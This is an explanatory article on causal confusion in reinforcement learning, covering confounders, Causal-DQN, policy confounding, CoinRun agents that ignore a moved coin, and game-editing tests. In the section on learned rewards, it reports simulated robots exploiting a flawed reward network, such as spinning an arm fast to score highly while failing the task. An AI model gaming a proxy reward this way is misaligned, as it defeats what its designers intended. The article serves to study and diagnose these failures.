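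The quality of the uncertainty estimate mattered. The researchers trained one ensemble of three networks and another of ten on the same steps, and let only one of the two choose the steps. Both ensembles learned faster when the larger one chose. The difference shrank when the researchers delayed active sampling, because longer uniform training had given both ensembles better estimates.

Scoring the whole data set takes a lot of computation, although the simple implementation still saved time overall in Maze. Updating scores only for the steps in the current batch takes less, but in Enduro this version needed twice as many gradient steps, because many scores were out of date, and ended with a slightly lower reward.

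Repeated sampling can also make training unstable. A step's target depends on the estimated value of the next situation, so training repeatedly on one step without its neighbours can make nearby Q-values explode. Gupta and colleagues saw this in the two games with short episodes and rare rewards. Limiting the size of each update and scoring and sampling whole episodes both helped.

### What resampling cannot supply

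Resampling can only give more weight to counterexamples that are in the data, so it can't help if the tile matches the right action at every recorded step. The networks might also all follow the tile, and their variance would then be low even on the steps where the tile is misleading.

High scores can also come from noise. Suppose a coin toss decides the reward at some step. No prediction can match the result every time, so the temporal-difference error stays high however often the agent trains on it. But disagreement between networks should fall once they have all learned the average reward. Gupta and colleagues left this comparison for future work. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty that learning can reduce, using an ensemble whose members each estimate a range of outcomes. In a test with 50 members, the disagreement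 between their averages followed the same trend as the uncertainty of a Bayesian model, and a separate estimate of the noise was only slightly low.

A robot experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows that rebalancing can work on real camera images. The robot has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. In the demonstrations, a white background accompanied the horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when a book lay on top, which made the top book fall. The policy succeeded in 44 per cent of trials. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background. Rebalancing the data accordingly raised success to 84 per cent.

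A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains classifiers to tell failed situations from successful ones. The classifiers appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but did not cause the mistake. A method for choosing training data can therefore also rely on a misleading correlation. Both methods learn from the policy's failures, so the robot has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct the data.

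### When the demonstrator saw more than the learner

Resampling does not help when the demonstrator acted on information the learner never receives. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside a pool of lava, where a gust of wind can push a moving agent into the lava. The demonstrator senses the wind, and moves forward when it is favourable and waits when it is not. The recordings show the moves but not the wind, so moving forward looks almost perfectly safe.

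In Traffic-World the counterexamples are rare, but here the demonstrator's skill has kept them out of the data entirely. The wind is a hidden confounder, and training more often on forward moves would only show the agent more successful ones.

An agent can also lack information because its training data omits earlier events. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents with memory that train on short segments cut from longer episodes. If the player who generated the data remembered what happened before the cut, those earlier events can influence both the recorded actions and the later rewards. An agent that sees only the segment may then learn a spurious correlation between the actions and the rewards.

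*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) proposes reweighting and resampling methods to correct for hidden confounders, and both can be combined with CQL. Unlike active sampling, these methods use weights meant to recover the effect of an intervention, which requires an extra assumption. Without such an assumption, the recordings are consistent with many different effects of the same action. For example, a forward move in bad wind could be fatal or harmless.

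### Causal-DQN and the worst case

Causal-DQN, which Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) present in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prepares for the worst of these worlds. It adapts DQN, a standard form of Q-learning for images. Instead of estimating an action's value, it estimates a lower bound L that the true value can't fall below:

L(s, a) = P(a | s) · [average of r + γ max L(s′, ·) when the demonstrator took a] + (1 − P(a | s)) · [r_min + γ · lowest max L(s″, ·) over all situations s″]

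P(a | s) is the share of cases with the learner's view s in which the demonstrator took action a. The recordings show what followed in those cases. In the rest, the demonstrator did something else, possibly for a hidden reason, so the formula assigns action a the lowest possible reward, r_min, and a move to the worst possible situation.

Suppose the corridor involves a single decision and the wind is favourable 70 per cent of the time. A safe move earns 1, falling into the lava earns −1, and waiting earns 0. The recorded average for moving forward is 1. The lower bound is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, which is also the true value for an agent that can't sense the wind.

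The bound can still lead to a bad choice. If the wind is favourable only 40 per cent of the time, moving forward has a true value of −0.2 and waiting has a true value of 0. The lower bounds are −0.2 for moving and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 for waiting, so the agent moves. The formula guarantees a minimum return, but the action with the highest minimum isn't always the best one.

During training, each observed step updates the values of all the actions. The demonstrator's action gets the usual Q-learning target, and every other action gets the worst-case target. Averaged over many steps, these updates give the formula above. The program estimates the worst situation by sampling many situations and taking the lowest value, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

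### Twelve games with part of the screen hidden

Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen in colour, while the learner saw grey images with parts masked out. The researchers used saliency maps to choose which parts to mask, looking for regions that the demonstrator relied on but that seemed unnecessary for good play. In Pong, they hid the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so with the opponent hidden, centre shots look better to the learner than they are.

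The demonstrator played live during training for a million steps, with an occasional random action, so the learner did not use a fixed set of recordings. The table gives scores for four of the games and the average over all 12, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, from the demonstrator's play | DQN, from its own play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
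| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 288.8 | 7,327.2 |
| Scaled average, 12 games | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games even though it saw less than the demonstrator did. In Gopher, where a farmer guards carrots from a gopher, the demonstrator followed the gopher's movements underground. Causal-DQN could not see the tunnel, so it waited near the centre and reacted when the gopher dug its way out, which worked better.

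These scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling the hidden information. The baselines were all versions of DQN, and ordinary DQN can fail on another player's data even when nothing is hidden, because it can't correct its value estimates for actions that player never tried. Causal-DQN lowers those estimates, much as CQL does. A comparison with CQL and behavioural cloning would help separate the benefit of the causal bound from that of general caution. The DQN that learned from its own play also began to improve after about three million steps, so part of its low score is due to the short training time.

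With a stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's scaled average was only 0.55. In Boxing it scored −16.9, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered. When the researchers moved the mask to the left half, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. As with active sampling, the agent can't learn behaviour that is missing from its data.

Causal-DQN does not correct for a visible misleading cue such as the yellow tile, because its bound gives high values to actions the demonstrator usually took in similar pictures, and the tile predicts those actions. In the Atari tests, the masks removed some possible misleading cues, such as the score display, before training.

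### Continuous actions and missing failures

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to robot arms, whose actions are continuous. The recorded expert knew the exact positions of the objects, but the learner sees small, blurry images in which the arm can hide them. Since a continuous policy almost never repeats an action exactly, the share P(a | s) is no longer usable. A second network, the discriminator, instead estimates how much an action resembles the demonstrator's, as a number D between 0 and 1. The policy then learns from

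D · (average Q over an ensemble) + (1 − D) · (lowest Q in the ensemble)

On 25 simulated image-based tasks, the method's average success rate was about 20 per cent higher than that of Flow Q-Learning, which it builds on. Success rose from 65 to 81 per cent for moving one cube and from 6 to 11 per cent for moving two.

The lowest value in an ensemble only loosely approximates the worst case in the theory. Each Q-network learns by the ordinary update from the same confounded recordings. If they all wrongly learn that a forward move is safe, even the lowest estimate will be too high. Disagreement among the networks can indicate that data are scarce, as it does in active sampling, but not that they all share an error.

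CauCRL, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds examples of failure. It learns a model that predicts what would have happened if the agent had taken a given action in a situation the demonstrator faced. Training fits the model to the recordings when that action matches the demonstrator's, and otherwise steers its predictions towards states that a less skilled agent reached, such as the lava. A limit on how sharply predictions can change keeps the predicted outcomes of similar actions close. The agent then learns from futures simulated by this model.

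The researchers tested CauCRL on three navigation tasks with positions and other state readings as input, so the results don't show how well it would work with images. In one task, a shortcut crosses three patches of swamp, each of which traps the agent 30 per cent of the time. Unlike the learner, the demonstrator can tell when a patch is safe. Three standard methods always took the shortcut and succeeded in 34.7 per cent of attempts, close to the 34.3 per cent (0.7³) chance of crossing all three patches without being trapped. CauCRL took the longer, safe route and always succeeded.

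In the hardest task, a four-legged robot had to avoid falling rocks. CauCRL succeeded in 81.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 62.9 per cent for the standard method it extends. But for this task the researchers also trained CauCRL's model on forced crossings, in which they overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the collisions. These interventions added failures that had been missing from the data because the demonstrator was skilled enough to avoid them.

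## Can an agent that gathers its own experience still be confused?

An online agent can correct some causal confusion by exploring, because each action it chooses is an intervention. Suppose a car that learns from reward has learned the rule "brake only when the brake light is on". While exploring, it will at some point press the pedal with the light off, avoid a collision and earn a better return, which corrects the rule.

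Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, make this argument formally. If X includes every direct cause of the action A, then

P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A)

so what the agent observes after an action is also what the action brings about. For example, an injury affects both an athlete's decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. It is a hidden confounder for a coach who studies the record, but not for the athlete, who knows about it. Schulte and Poupart conclude that causal models have most to offer in offline learning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats online learning as repeated intervention, which needs no assumption about the environment's causal structure beyond the order of events.

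This argument is correct about the effects of actions, but causal confusion is a mistake about features. If every level of a game ends with a coin beside a wall, an agent can correctly learn that running right earns a reward without learning whether the coin or the wall matters. Moving the coin away from the wall would show which one matters, but the agent may have no action that does this. Even if it has one, it must take that action often enough to learn from the result.

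### A good policy stops meeting the informative cases

*Bad Habits* demonstrates policy confounding in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it, and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once the agent consistently takes a different route for each signal, it can tell which goal is right from its location alone. It can then forget the signal and still earn the full return.

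Formally, a policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for example,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy visits, while the right side covers every situation with the same representation, visited or not. A trained agent that arrives at the green goal always earns +1, but an agent placed there by hand would earn +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

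To test for this, the researchers added ice that made the agent slip from one route to the other. They trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's latest experience. The agents' return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they committed to their preferred routes. DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When the store held only the latest 10,000 steps, DQN's return on the ice fell, but taking a random action 10 per cent of the time could prevent the drop.

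Random actions protected PPO from confusion in this maze but not in Key2Door, where the agent fetches a key from one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Training episodes start near the key, so a trained agent always has the key by the time it reaches the door. In the test, the agent starts beside the door without the key.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how quickly the informative case disappears as the policy improves. The table describes the cell beside the door. An action's advantage here is its value minus the average value over all visits to that cell, with or without the key.

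| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance that the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83 per cent of its visits to this cell. Weighting each update by the action's value gives every successful arrival a weight of 1, which pushes the network towards "move right in this cell". With the advantage as the weight instead, the common case of arriving with the key shrinks to a weight of 0.006 as the policy improves, while the rare case of arriving without it keeps a large one. Suau proves that the advantage always includes a factor of 1 − P, where P is how often that situation and action occur among those the representation treats as the same.

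Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of three small grid tasks, while agents trained on raw values did poorly in the test versions. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect. Suau suggests this is why PPO failed in the earlier study. He draws no conclusion about more complex tasks. A larger weight also can't help with a situation the agent never encounters.

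In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle and colleagues argue more generally that the policy that collects the data largely determines which spurious correlations an agent can detect. They formalise the problem of identifying causal structure in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards. With too little exploration, many algorithms become confused, including some with PAC-MDP guarantees, which limit how many steps an algorithm is likely to spend acting noticeably worse than the best policy.

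The two findings are compatible because the guarantee applies to return in the training environment. In the maze, an agent that forgets the signal earns the best possible return as long as there is no ice, so it meets even the strictest standard for training return. Lyle and colleagues found that confusion could cause catastrophic failure after only a mild change in conditions.

One proposed remedy is an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting, which avoided confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks. In Key2Door, for example, such a test would be walking to the door without the key. An agent that only maximises return has no reason to do this, because it takes time and earns no reward.

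### Rewarding an agent for exposing errors

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes a method that rewards an agent for testing a causal model learned from its own experience. The model predicts each feature's next value from the current values of all the features, using linear regression with a penalty that removes weak links. The remaining links form a causal graph G. The method then rewards the agent for behaviour that might prove the graph wrong, adds the new data and refits the model.

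They define the right graph as the one with the smallest prediction error under the worst possible policy:

G* = arg min over G of max over π of L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the graph's average error on data from policy π. A model that predicts sunrise from a rooster's crow does well while the observer stays near the rooster but fails under a policy that moves the observer away, so this definition rules it out.

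With enough data, random behaviour is sufficient to identify the correct causal graph if that graph predicts everything perfectly, but noise can prevent this. Suppose a reliable feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while a spurious feature is always right except in one remote state. A model that has to choose between them will rely on the reliable feature only if the remote state makes up more than 5 per cent of the relevant data. If reaching that state takes n correct choices in a row between two actions, a random policy gets there about once in 2ⁿ attempts. For n = 5 that is about 3 per cent, so the model uses the spurious feature however long the random policy runs.

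Volodin and colleagues built a grid game, KeyChest, in which an agent that gathers its own experience can still learn the wrong cause. The agent's health falls at every step, and food restores it. The agent also collects keys, which it uses up by opening chests for reward. In two of the three versions, the agent usually has a key when it eats, and food sometimes appears to be in cells that contain none. A model can therefore predict health better by treating keys as part of what restores it. To expose the error, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

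The researchers compared three intervention rewards:

- The edge reward targets one link in the graph. If the model holds that keys raise health, the agent earns reward for having many keys and low health.
- The node reward pays the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while keeping everything else much the same.
- The loss reward equals the model's prediction error, so the agent looks for any situation that the model gets wrong.

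In the version with randomly placed items and no such pattern, random behaviour and ordinary reward training both led to the right graph. In the other two versions they almost never did, whereas agents trained on intervention rewards found it more often. In the version where the researchers compared all three intervention rewards, the loss reward worked best because it doesn't depend on first picking the right link or feature to test. Agents trained on the edge and node rewards stopped finding good policies as the game grew more complex.

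This is good evidence that deliberate tests can succeed where ordinary exploration fails. But the model received features computed by a hand-written function, such as the number of keys, so it never had to find a key in an image. The researchers also scored the graph rather than the agent's return, and a policy trained afterwards could still ignore the graph.

### When no action separates the cue from the reward

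Some cues are beyond the agent's control. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball whatever the agent does. Another example is the coin's position in CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of each level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. The agent can't move the coin, so even if it explored every level completely, it would never find a coin anywhere else.

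Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million steps, giving them only the pixels on the screen. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that just moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

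The coin may have influenced the agents somewhat in the original experiment. Langosco and colleagues compared them with a policy for which the coin was invisible, and the agents ran past the coin less often.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and randomising more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by moving the coin only slightly. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could then cope with coins anywhere in the level. In both cases the agents explored no differently from before, and the missing intervention came from the change in the levels.

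A little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues used cheese mazes with the same corner cue as the offline Maze data of Gupta and colleagues, but let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Agents trained to reach a yellow line were tested on a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because in training the agents would have earned the same reward for seeking yellow objects as for seeking lines.

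The proxy can also be something the agent needs to earn reward. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys they had already collected.

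An agent can also have two different confusions at once. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates future return. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference across 950 images. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the policy continued through the wall in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall, but the policy had learned to move right, so correcting the critic alone might not correct the behaviour.

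One objection is that these agents had stopped learning by the time of the test. An online agent that kept learning would often run into the misplaced coin by accident and receive a reward, which would probably correct it eventually. But this requires a working reward signal after deployment, and the agent would make mistakes before it was corrected. Such accidents could also be rare in tasks where pursuing the wrong goal leads the agent away from the right one.

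More recent work suggests that confused agents at least choose consistently. Brown and Young gave each object in their pixel mazes a score for each agent, based on how often the agent chose it over others. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of pairs left out of the calculation. Training did not require this consistency, because most of these pairs were new to the agent. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of objects it trained on. A designer could use such a model to identify a likely wrong goal before testing the agent.

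### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

If the agent can't create the informative cases, another program can look for them. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, which compares images from training with unrewarded images from 50 test levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent trained on the average of these rewards collected the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels, and this rose to 71.70 per cent when a person picked the right candidate. These results are a clear improvement, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the method needs images from the new environment.

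Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose an agent always runs to a corner, and the cheese is there in 999 of 1,000 levels. Its regret is zero in those levels and large in the remaining one. Ordinary training would show the agent that level 0.1 per cent of the time, whereas selecting for high regret would show it much more often.

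In theory, this works no matter how rare the informative levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy's return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. The basic proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level and that the program always finds the levels with the highest regret.

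Real programs have to search for those levels. The simpler method stores high-regret levels and replays them, while a more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. In the task with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were informative, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it was robust at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

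Outside a simple grid game, a program usually has to estimate the best possible return from the highest score so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in a version of Keys and Chests, where agents rarely reached a high score by chance. If there were no informative levels, ACCEL could keep agents from learning the wrong goal only when its edits could create some. The method therefore needs a simulator that can move the cheese and a reward that remains correct when the cheese moves.

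### When the reward itself is confused

So far the reward has been right, and the agent has had too few chances to learn from it. If a network has learned the reward from people's preferences, the agent can explore widely and still receive the wrong correction. Tien and colleagues studied this with simulated robots. In their standard model, the probability of preferring behaviour B to behaviour A is

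exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

where r is the total reward the network assigns to a behaviour. The researchers generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check the result. The networks received readings such as joint angles, speeds and distances instead of images, so the experiments leave out the problem of finding features in pixels.

They trained each reward network on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

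| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward: policy trained on it / on the true reward | Success rate: policy trained on the learned reward / on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

The reward networks judged new comparisons well, but all three gave the worse policy the higher score, so the fault lay in the networks.

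In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Speed had correlated slightly with reward in the comparisons, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of speed adds 0.05 to the reward. At the recorded speeds of up to 5, this adds at most 0.25 and hardly affects the network's accuracy. A policy that reaches a speed of 100 gains 5, which can outweigh the penalty for missing the target. Optimisation therefore pushes the agent towards states where the correlation no longer holds.

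Removing the irrelevant readings greatly improved the reaching policy. Doing the same for feeding didn't help, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth matters to the task and the network had learned to use it incorrectly. For scratching, the learned reward failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and no irrelevant readings. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an explicit signal that the robot had scratched the itch.

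Missing information did more harm to the reward network than to the policy. When neither could observe the food on the spoon, a policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but one trained on the learned reward succeeded 4 per cent of the time because it brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. Errors in the preferences also did harm that did not show up in the reward networks' accuracy. Some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than networks trained on less data with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

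Exploration can't correct these errors, because the confused network also scores whatever the agent tries. The robot receives a high reward for spinning its arm, which reinforces the mistake. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the comparisons, but this made performance worse. Another option is to collect new preferences while the policy trains, so that someone sees the spinning arm and rates it below a successful reach. The researchers consider this promising but explored it only in a preliminary experiment.

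## How can one tell that a trained agent relies on the wrong feature?

Researchers have to look inside a policy or change the game to find out which features the policy relies on. A high training return or a low validation loss doesn't show this, and watching the agent play may not either. Misleading cues can be easy to miss. Researchers had used the Atari game Pong as a standard test for years before anyone noticed that it contains one.

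### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. A player scores when the other misses, and the game ends at 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and 21. The built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

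The opponent's paddle is therefore a good substitute for the ball. The paddles move over a range of about 156 pixels. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a correlation of 0.996 means that estimating its height from the opponent's paddle gives a typical error of about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that lines up with the opponent will usually hit the ball. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue. The correlation could be lower in a skilled agent's games, because it wins points by sending the ball where the opponent isn't, but the ball is then moving away from the agent, which doesn't yet need to line up with it.

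The researchers discovered the shortcut with an agent called a SCoBot, whose decisions people can read as a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, these tests compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. To check whether ordinary deep networks had learned the same rule, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both kinds of agent had averaged scores of about 16 or 17 in the normal game, but with the opponent hidden they did no better than random play, even though the ball was still visible.

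Knowing where the opponent's paddle is can help an agent aim past it, so the paddle isn't purely a nuisance feature. The agents' mistake was to use the paddle's position to locate the ball.

### Why saliency maps missed the problem

To make a saliency map, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the current frame and measure how much the policy changes:

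S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blurred patch, and u is the list of the network's scores for the possible actions. Repeating this for patches across the frame produces the map.

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to expose a cue they had planted. In three games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen to show which action an expert would take. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's action with these hints and a control group to do so with random hints. Both groups played at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games because only the first group depended on the hints.

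The maps also helped non-experts. The researchers showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. From the videos alone, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent as more robust, compared with 58.1 per cent when the videos included saliency maps.

In Pong, however, Delfosse and colleagues' maps for two kinds of deep agent highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player would watch these objects, so the maps suggested that the agents tracked the ball and aimed past the opponent. The opponent's paddle did affect the agents' choices, but the maps couldn't show how. The paddle is highlighted whether an agent uses it to aim its shot or to find the ball. A highlight on hint pixels is easier to interpret because those pixels have no legitimate use in the game.

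Greydanus and colleagues' own map of a Pong agent looked quite different. As the ball approached, the agent seemed to attend to little except its own paddle, and after a winning shot it attended to the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements and had overfitted to this opponent. That is close to the later finding, but the map did not indicate that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle. One possible reason is that this agent had a memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so the agent could still use what it had seen in earlier frames.

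Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations based on three types of saliency map by deliberately changing Atari games. They found that researchers often state such explanations in ways that cannot be falsified, and they recommend using the maps to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it. For example, if a map highlights the opponent's paddle in Pong, researchers can hide or freeze the paddle and measure the return to see how much the agent depends on it over a whole game.

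### Editing a game while it runs

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) modifies Atari games by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory during play, because the games' source code isn't public. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' movement.

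Finding the right cell is the hard part. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50, but only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game replaces the value in cell 50 at the next step. To create the "lazy enemy" version, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value while the ball is heading towards the agent. The opponent therefore freezes after each of its shots and moves again once the agent has returned the ball.

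The first release had 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations on more than 33 games. Some variations change only colours, while others change how objects move, where they start or whether they appear.

### Six algorithms on 17 games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used 32 of these variations, across 17 games, to test agents trained only on the originals. The pixel-based agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, using DQN, one of its relatives (C51, MDQN or i-DQN), PPO, or IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent then played 30 episodes of every version without further training.

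The table gives scores before and after the change for three of the algorithms and for the people in the same study. The agents' scores are averages over the middle half of their episodes, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad ones.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
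| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks line up and stop moving | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
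| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Pong, the other three algorithms also lost badly to the frozen opponent, scoring between −13 and −18. IMPALA did not lose badly, but it had been a weaker player to begin with.

Every algorithm's average score across all the games dropped significantly. IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert human players, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people. However, in StarGunner, a shooting game, stopping the flying enemies raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106.

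The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of raw pixels. SCoBots, which work from named objects and the relations between them, had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. Other agents received images masked to keep only the game's objects. Their score fell only from 94 to 80 when their boxer turned red, and from 18 to 12 against the frozen Pong opponent. But when the two boxers swapped positions, it fell from 94 to −53, while the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell only from 99 to 57. Describing the screen as objects made these agents less sensitive to colour, but they still relied on where the objects usually were.

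### How people handled the same changes

Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128, excluding those who didn't finish, had clearly stopped playing or reported technical problems. Each person played one of 15 games, which left eight or nine people per game. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played one changed version for 15 minutes.

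People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but also raised the reward for a robbery, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers think the Ms. Pac-Man players may have been tired, or may have learned routes that didn't suit the new maze. Relying on those routes would be a milder form of the agents' mistake.

Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Having half the participants play the changed version first could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the change.

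Some participants had also learned too little for a change to the game to hurt their play much. In Boxing, people did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random, both before and after the change. In Pong, they averaged −15.2 in the original game, where random play scores −20.6. DQN and PPO averaged −15 against the frozen opponent, so even after their scores collapsed, they did about as well as these people had in the original game. The study is good evidence that the changes affect agents and people differently, but it doesn't show how a skilled human would cope in these two games.

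### Does a lower score reveal a misleading cue?

An agent may do badly in a changed game simply because the game is unfamiliar. To address this, Blüml and colleagues use simplifications, which they define as changes that don't make people's scores worse. They argue that these changes don't make the task harder, so an agent that fails after one must have been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons.

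This is stronger evidence against difficulty as the explanation than against unfamiliarity, because a change that is trivial for a person can still give the network inputs unlike any it has trained on.

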